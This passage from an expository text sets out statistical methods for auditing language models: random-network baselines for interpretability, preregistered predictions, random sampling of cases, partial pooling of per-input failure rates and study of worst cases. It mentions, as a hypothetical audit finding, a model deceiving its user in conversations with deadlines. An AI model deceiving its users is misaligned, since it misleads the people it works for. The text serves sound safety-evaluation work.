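In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. It compared so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for this. Méloux and colleagues found a similar effect in an untrained language network with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to tell positive from negative reviews. The probe did better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

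The probe may have used information about the words, some of which passes through even a random network. But its success couldn't show that the network had learned anything about sentiment. Researchers can test for this by comparing their result with results from many random versions of the same network. When Méloux and colleagues did this for probes, some apparent findings disappeared and the others became much weaker. They consider this test a very low bar, because an explanation can pass it and still be wrong about the trained network.

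In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. One language model described when each feature was active, and they tested whether the description helped a language model pick out text in which the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. When they replaced each token's representation with new noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

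The features were different, however. In random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer. In trained networks, the features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The average score did not show this difference. An auditor should therefore choose a measure on which a trained network ought to differ from a random one, and check that it does.

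A single-case explanation needs a baseline too. For example, an auditor testing a description of one conversation's activations could give a predictor the description from a different conversation instead. If the predictions are just as good, the original description contributed nothing specific to its conversation.

Another safeguard is to fix predictions in advance. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. An auditor can do this for one input by writing down the explanation, the planned edits and the expected results before making any of the edits. Suppose the explanation implies that five of ten edits will stop a behaviour and the other five won't. Someone who knew only that five would work would have a 1 in 252 chance of guessing which five. The auditor must use new edits, because an explanation written to fit earlier experiments will usually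 match their results.

### Choosing which cases to study

Striking cases are a poor guide to how often a method works or a problem occurs. Karvonen and colleagues present four hand-picked investigations, but they also publish 20 chosen at random, which readers can use to judge the system's usual quality. If a reader found 15 of those 20 explanations convincing, the share for the whole collection would probably lie between 51% and 91%. That range is wide, but it is better evidence of the system's usual quality than any number of hand-picked successes.

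Random selection also answers part of the objection that nobody can read a billion conversations. A random sample of a given size is about as precise for a billion conversations as for a million. Automated systems can help by running thousands of investigations, as CHIVE does, while people check a random sample of the results. Auditors still need to search deliberately for very rare failures.

An auditor who studies only failures can easily mistake the cause. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Nickels, Howard and Best, 2012) describes this problem in research on people who had lost the ability to read made-up words. Some researchers selected people because they had this reading problem, found that they also tended to have trouble with the sounds of speech, and concluded that the speech problem caused the reading problem. Another team then described a man,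 H.B., who had severe trouble with speech sounds but read made-up words normally. One such case is enough to refute the claim that trouble with speech sounds always causes the reading problem, although researchers have to test the person repeatedly to rule out luck.

If every conversation where a model deceived its user involved a deadline, the auditor should next look at all conversations with deadlines, including those without deception. Deadlines might be common in all conversations, or matter only in combination with something else.

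### Estimating the risk of one input from many

An auditor can let the data determine how much to pool results across inputs, from one average for all of them to a separate study of each. The first step is to measure how much the inputs differ. A wide range of results isn't enough to show that they do. In one treatment study that Nickels and colleagues describe, patients correctly named between 13% and 88% of pictures they had previously failed to name, yet a statistical test found no significant difference between patients in how well the treatment worked. In another study, the same test did find differences between patients. A non-significant result may also mean that there were too few data to detect a difference.

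Suppose an auditor runs 500 random inputs 16 times each and finds an overall failure rate of 5%. If every input carried the same risk, the number of failures per input would have a variance of 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.76. The auditor finds a variance of 3.04, which is four times as large. For *k* runs per input, this ratio R gives the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (R − 1)/(k − 1) = 3/15 = 0.2

So 20% of the variance in single runs comes from differences between inputs and the rest from chance.

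The second step is to look for groups of inputs that explain these differences. The inputs could be grouped by task, such as coding and negotiation, or by the mechanisms the model seems to use to handle them. The auditor should find the groups in one part of the data and check them in another, because almost any collection of inputs can be divided in a way that makes the groups look different.

The third step is partial pooling, which combines each input's own failure rate with the average:

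estimate = w × the input's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

The weight *w* is the share of the variance in the inputs' own rates that reflects lasting differences between them. As with the averages of Reddit posts, it equals k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC], which is 3.2/4 = 0.8 here. It is higher if the inputs differ more or the auditor has run each one more often.

| Failures in 16 runs | Input's own rate | Average for all inputs | Partially pooled estimate |
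|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 25% | 5% | 21% |
| 16 | 100% | 5% | 81% |

An input that never failed in 16 runs gets an estimated failure rate of 1% instead of zero, because that many runs can easily miss a small risk. If the auditor has found useful groups, the estimate moves towards the group's average instead. With the same weight, an input with no failures would get 1.8% in a group that fails 9% of the time and 0.2% in a group that fails 1% of the time.

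The benefit is greatest when each input has few runs. The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error, in percentage points, for an auditor who already has good estimates of the average and the ICC.

| Runs per input | Using only the average | Using only the input's own rate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

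With four runs, the average and the input's own rate are equally inaccurate, and combining them is clearly better than using either alone. With 100 runs, the average hardly affects the combined estimate. For an input the auditor hasn't run, *w* is zero and the average is the best available estimate.

Partial pooling minimises the typical error over all inputs, but its estimates can be misleading for unusual ones. If an input's true failure rate is 100%, the estimate of 81% is too low. The formula also treats the inputs as draws from one population, so the estimates may be wrong for kinds of input missing from the sample.

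In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published HiBayES, a framework for such analyses. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which might treat each task's success rate as a draw from a distribution for its subject area, and each area's average as a draw from a wider distribution. The software estimates all the levels together and reports how uncertain each estimate is. The institute designed HiBayES partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since long tests of agents are expensive. Schwartz and Dell recommend similar models for patients' test scores that treat both patients and test items as samples from larger populations. An auditor could treat inputs and wordings the same way.

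### Finding structure that most cases share

Partial pooling works well for a number such as a failure rate. Networks of cause and effect are harder to pool, because two people may differ in which variables are connected. Kathleen Gates and Molenaar developed a method called GIMME for this problem. It needs many measurements of each person over time, such as daily reports of mood and behaviour.

As *100 days of Adolescence* explains, the method starts with an empty network for every person. It adds a connection to everyone's network if doing so would significantly improve the fit for at least 75% of the people, and repeats this until no other connection qualifies. It then adds further connections to the networks of people whose data still don't fit well. At each stage, it removes connections that have stopped being useful. The software tests each connection person by person and never pools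 everyone's data into a single series. A later version, described in *Exploring Family Interactions*, also groups people with similar networks, then adds connections that most members of a subgroup need.

Pooling the data first can give a different result. *Characterizing heterogeneity in early adolescent reward networks* compared the two approaches on brain activity in young adolescents. GIMME found 19 connections for the group, five of which were missing from the pooled model. The pooled model had ten connections that GIMME's network lacked. A connection that is strong in a minority of people could appear in pooled data and still fail GIMME's 75% test. The comparison doesn't show which network is more accurate.

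The method estimates the strength of a shared connection separately for each person, so the connection can be stronger in some people than in others, or even positive in one person and negative in another. An auditor could adapt the rule to circuits by first keeping the edges that matter on at least 75% of inputs, then adding, for each input, any other edges that matter on it. The auditor would still have to disable the edges and check the effect.

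### Examining the worst cases

The last step is to study by hand the inputs with the highest estimated risk. The auditor should first run them again, because some will have failed so often partly by chance. Suppose that ten of the 500 inputs still fail in more than half of the new runs, and that in seven of them the user has given an agent a deadline. The auditor removes the deadline from these seven and measures how each input's failure rate changes, then adds a deadline to similar inputs that were safe. If failure rates fall in the first set and rise in the second, the deadline is probably a cause of failure for these inputs.

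To generalize, the auditor then draws a new random sample of inputs with deadlines, predicts the failure rate, and runs the model on them. If many fail, the auditor has found a condition that predicts failures beyond the original seven inputs. If few fail, the deadline must matter only in combination with something else that those seven share, and comparing the seven with the new inputs that didn't fail may show what it is.
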